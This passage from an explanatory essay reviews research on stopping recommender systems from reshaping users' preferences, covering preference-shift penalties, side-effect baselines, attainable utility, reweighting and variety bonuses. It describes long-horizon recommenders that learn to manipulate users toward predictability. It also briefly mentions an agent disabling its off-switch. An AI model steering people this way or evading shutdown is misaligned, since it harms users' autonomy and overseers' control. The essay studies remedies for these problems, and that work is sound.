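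The click example shows how stability can fail. If a calm user clicked on the political post 35 percent of the time, that post would score higher than the apolitical one even under the path-specific objective, so the recommender would show it and the user would still end up angry. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. They also acknowledge that the material someone finds most interesting may be what radicalizes them.

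Their experiment protected readers' interests but let the recommender influence who stayed, because they considered it legitimate to build loyalty through good service. The audience therefore shifted about as much as before. A recommender trained this way could still benefit from keeping predictable readers and losing the rest.

The method is also hard to apply to real people. Even a randomized experiment cannot measure the required effect over more than one step without further assumptions, because nobody can observe what an angry user would have clicked on if they had received the same posts and stayed calm. A simulation can calculate this, but only if its model of people is right.

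### Learning how preferences change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users, then penalizing changes that differ from those the designers trust. This method addresses side effects as well as incentives.

A platform records what it showed people and what they chose, but not what they wanted. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from past recommendations and choices. They assume a rule for how people choose, use it to turn the estimated preferences into a predicted choice, and adjust the network until its predictions match the real choices.

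A simulation can test a new recommender before anyone uses it. The network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender offers a selection, and the program simulates a choice and adds it to the user's history. Repeating these steps many times gives a forecast of how preferences would develop under that recommender.

Carroll and colleagues then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", which they define as changes in preferences that designers trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change. Another is the natural preference shift, which is how preferences would develop if a person could see and consider everything available. Nobody can do that, so they use preferences under a random recommender as an approximation.

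If r(u) is the engagement that a chosen item would produce in someone with preferences u, the penalized recommender maximizes the sum over time of

r(current preferences) + r(initial preferences) + r(natural preferences).

Carroll and colleagues score a recommendation by how well it would suit the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations. They derive this score from an objective that subtracts a penalty for distance from the safe shifts. The three terms of the score had equal weight in the experiments.

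| Recommender | Engagement | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training got the most engagement, but it changed users' preferences so much that, on average, they chose things they would have slightly disliked at the start. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less. It had no incentive to change later preferences, so myopic training doesn't prevent drift here either.

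The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and lowered its engagement by about 30 percent. This rise is weak evidence of success because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. Carroll and colleagues' plots of users' preferences are more informative, and they show preferences staying closer to the initial and natural ones. The loss of engagement looks smaller when the penalized recommender is compared with a myopic one, which got only 8 percent more engagement.

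### A simulation with predictable places

Carroll and colleagues built their simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement. Items and preferences are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Users tend to choose items close to their preferences, but how consistently they do so depends on where their preferences lie on the circle. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to e^(β cos θ), where θ is the angle and a higher β means more consistent choices. The parameter β has peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees.

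When offered an even mix of the simulation's 36 types of item, users with preferences at 80 degrees make choices with an entropy of about 4.9 bits, and their average engagement is about 0.45. For users at 270 degrees, the figures are about 3.7 bits and 0.86. A recommender can therefore nearly double its reward by moving someone's preferences from 80 to 270 degrees, and the long-horizon recommender did push users towards 270. This shows that such a recommender can have an incentive to make people more predictable, but not that real preferences vary in this way.

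The natural baseline also moves most users towards more consistent choices. Users started at around 130 degrees, and with random recommendations most of them drifted towards the smaller peak, because the simulation assumes that people gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. A penalty based on that baseline would not discourage this drift.

Random recommendations also reflect the catalogue. If 80 percent of a site's articles were celebrity gossip, its "natural" reader would be someone who had read mostly gossip.

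The results above used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, which a real platform would not know. So Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on the network's forecasts and tested them against the true rules. The penalty still worked, with the penalized recommender scoring 15.52 on the summed metric and the unpenalized one 3.36.

The forecasts were less reliable as an audit. They put the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and its engagement under natural preferences at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. They still ranked the two recommenders correctly. A company could perhaps use such a model to choose between recommenders, but should not rely on it to measure how much a recommender changes people.

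### Why unchanged preferences are a poor target

A penalty for any departure from someone's initial preferences would reward a recommender for keeping those preferences unchanged. Suppose a listener's taste would move 60 degrees from pop towards jazz whatever the service did. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the item that suits the listener best is at 60 degrees. If the recommender gives equal weight to current and initial preferences, the best item is at 30 degrees. Adding the natural preferences, which have also moved to 60 degrees, moves the best item to 41 degrees. The penalized recommender would keep offering music that the listener had partly outgrown, and if recommendations influence tastes, it would slow the change.

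Carroll and colleagues recognize this danger and use initial preferences as only one of the three terms. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between removing an incentive to change people and creating an incentive to preserve them. They usually prefer removing the incentive to change people, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

Researchers working on robots and other agents have run into the same problem. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues study agents that lose reward for changing their surroundings. Each penalty compares the world with a baseline, and a poor baseline can produce odd behaviour.

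| Baseline | What the agent did in a grid world | What a recommender might do |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Took sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it | Stop a listener's tastes from developing |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Saved a vase from breaking, collected the reward, then put it back to break | Introduce a listener to opera, then steer them away from it |
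| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these | Pay once for each change it causes, with nothing to gain by reversing it |

Carroll and colleagues' natural preferences are a baseline of the second type, because they are the preferences a user would have if recommendations had been random from the beginning. The baseline for someone who came to love opera through the service would still be a person who had never discovered it, so the recommender could keep gaining by steering them away from opera.

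The third baseline depends on what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would crash the car. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it while driving. For a recommender, doing nothing could mean showing an empty page, the newest items or a random selection, and each choice would make different changes count as side effects.

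### Options instead of preferences

A side-effect penalty also needs a measure of how much has changed. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability. The reachability of a state is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is at most 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline, and gains in some states do not cancel losses in others.

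Suppose a listener could come to enjoy any of four genres, but after a year of narrow recommendations will listen to only one. If we set γ to 1, which ignores how long changes take, the penalty is 0.75 because three of the four states are out of reach. For a second listener, who plays one genre every evening but would happily try the others, the penalty is 0. The two listeners may be equally predictable, but people may object to losing options, and the penalty measures that loss more closely than predictability does.

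But these are states the agent can bring about. A recommender that made listeners so suggestible that it could move them to any genre would lose no options, so it would incur no penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a measure that would register this change. Their attainable utility penalty is based on a set of additional goals and asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

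penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect if it pursued goal i from then on. The absolute value penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose it because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve most goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

Their full method behaved as intended in all five of their grid worlds, although they generated its additional goals at random. As few as five such goals were enough, perhaps because breaking or trapping things hinders many goals. A version that used the starting state as its baseline interfered with a process already under way, as the sushi agent did.

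These papers don't test either measure on people. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical beyond grid worlds because it compares every pair of states. A user with only 1,000 possible states of mind would require a million pairs. Attainable utility avoids that calculation, but a recommender company would still have to choose the additional goals and predict how users respond.

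### Correcting the data

Removing incentives can't stop a feedback loop that narrows behaviour without benefiting the learner, because no incentive drives the loop. Engineers can instead correct the data that the loop distorts. The usual correction, called inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by the probability that the system would show the item.

Suppose a service shows a cookery video on 900 of 1,000 visits and gets 270 clicks, and shows a chess video on the other 100 visits and gets 40. Retraining on raw clicks would favour the cookery video. Dividing each video's clicks by its probability of being shown (0.9 for cookery and 0.1 for chess) gives 300 and 400, which shows that people are more likely to click on the chess video when they see it.

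Reweighting works badly for items the service seldom shows. If the chess video had appeared on only ten visits and received four clicks, the estimate would still be 400, but one fewer click would reduce it to 300. An item that was never shown has no data to reweight, just as a lender has no repayment records for the people it rejected.

Exploration fills such gaps by occasionally showing items the system would not normally choose. The sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied did this by accident on a real platform. The recommender seems to have learned more about users' tastes, but users also stayed up later, which the platform did not want.

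Even random exploration may fail to reveal what people prefer. The listener in the earlier music example enjoyed jazz more than pop but always played whichever album was on top. If the service randomized the order, she would play each album every time it came first, and her choices would suggest that she liked both equally. The service would need some other evidence, such as a rating.

Reweighting also cannot show whether tastes have changed. If months of cookery videos have made someone fond of cookery, the corrected data will accurately reflect that fondness.

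### Rewarding variety

A company can also limit how much of a feed comes from any one category, or add a bonus for variety to the recommender's objective. If the bonus is τ times the entropy of the recommendations, the recommender spreads its choices more evenly as τ rises.

Lankireddy and colleagues' model of folk and jazz listeners shows a possible drawback of the entropy bonus. Suppose recommending jazz earns a reward of x and recommending folk earns −x, where x is the listener's taste. The recommender that maximizes this reward plus the bonus has an average recommendation of tanh(x/τ), which is the curve from their model with *a* equal to 1/τ. A bonus with τ of 1 or more therefore keeps individuals unpredictable by making all their tastes alike, while a smaller τ lets their tastes move apart.

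Variety can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, opposing views polarized people, so a rule requiring political balance in every feed would have polarized them even if the recommender had no incentive to.

In Yang and colleagues' shopping simulation, variety also depended on the type of recommender. In the nearest test on real people, Jo and Raghavan paid chatbot users a bonus for originality, which restored some of the diversity in the users' camera pitches, but they did not change the chatbot's training.

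For a system scored on prediction error, Boeken and colleagues' variance correction avoids the risk of setting a bonus too high or too low, but it does not reward variety and would not stop a feedback loop.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right remedy depends on why people are becoming more predictable. If designers have rewarded low surprisal, as with the office electricity controller, they can remove that reward or reduce its weight. The other remedies matter more when the drift occurs without such a reward.

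| Remedy | Designers reward predictability | Training finds the incentive | Feedback loop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic training, with or without approval | Blocks only plans that pay off later | Yes, unless an outer loop restores it | No | Toy environments and language models |
| Context swapping | Untested | In simple environments | No | Toy environments |
| Path-specific objective | Yes, if people's habits are the protected part | Yes, for the paths it removes | No | Simulation |
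| Penalty against a baseline | Can outweigh the reward | Can outweigh the incentive | Partly, because side effects count too | Simulation |
| Reweighting and exploration | No | No | Partly | One accidental case on a real platform |
| Reward for variety | Can outweigh the reward | Can outweigh the incentive | Partly | Simulation, and a trial that paid writers |

None of the experiments on myopic training, context swapping, path-specific objectives or baseline penalties involved real users. Carroll and colleagues' method may be the easiest to try, because it needs only records of what people saw and chose. A platform could randomly assign users to the same recommender with or without the penalty. The platform would have to compare the groups using measures outside the training objective, such as how well a newly trained model predicts each group's behavior and whether people say a year later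 that they are glad of what they watched.
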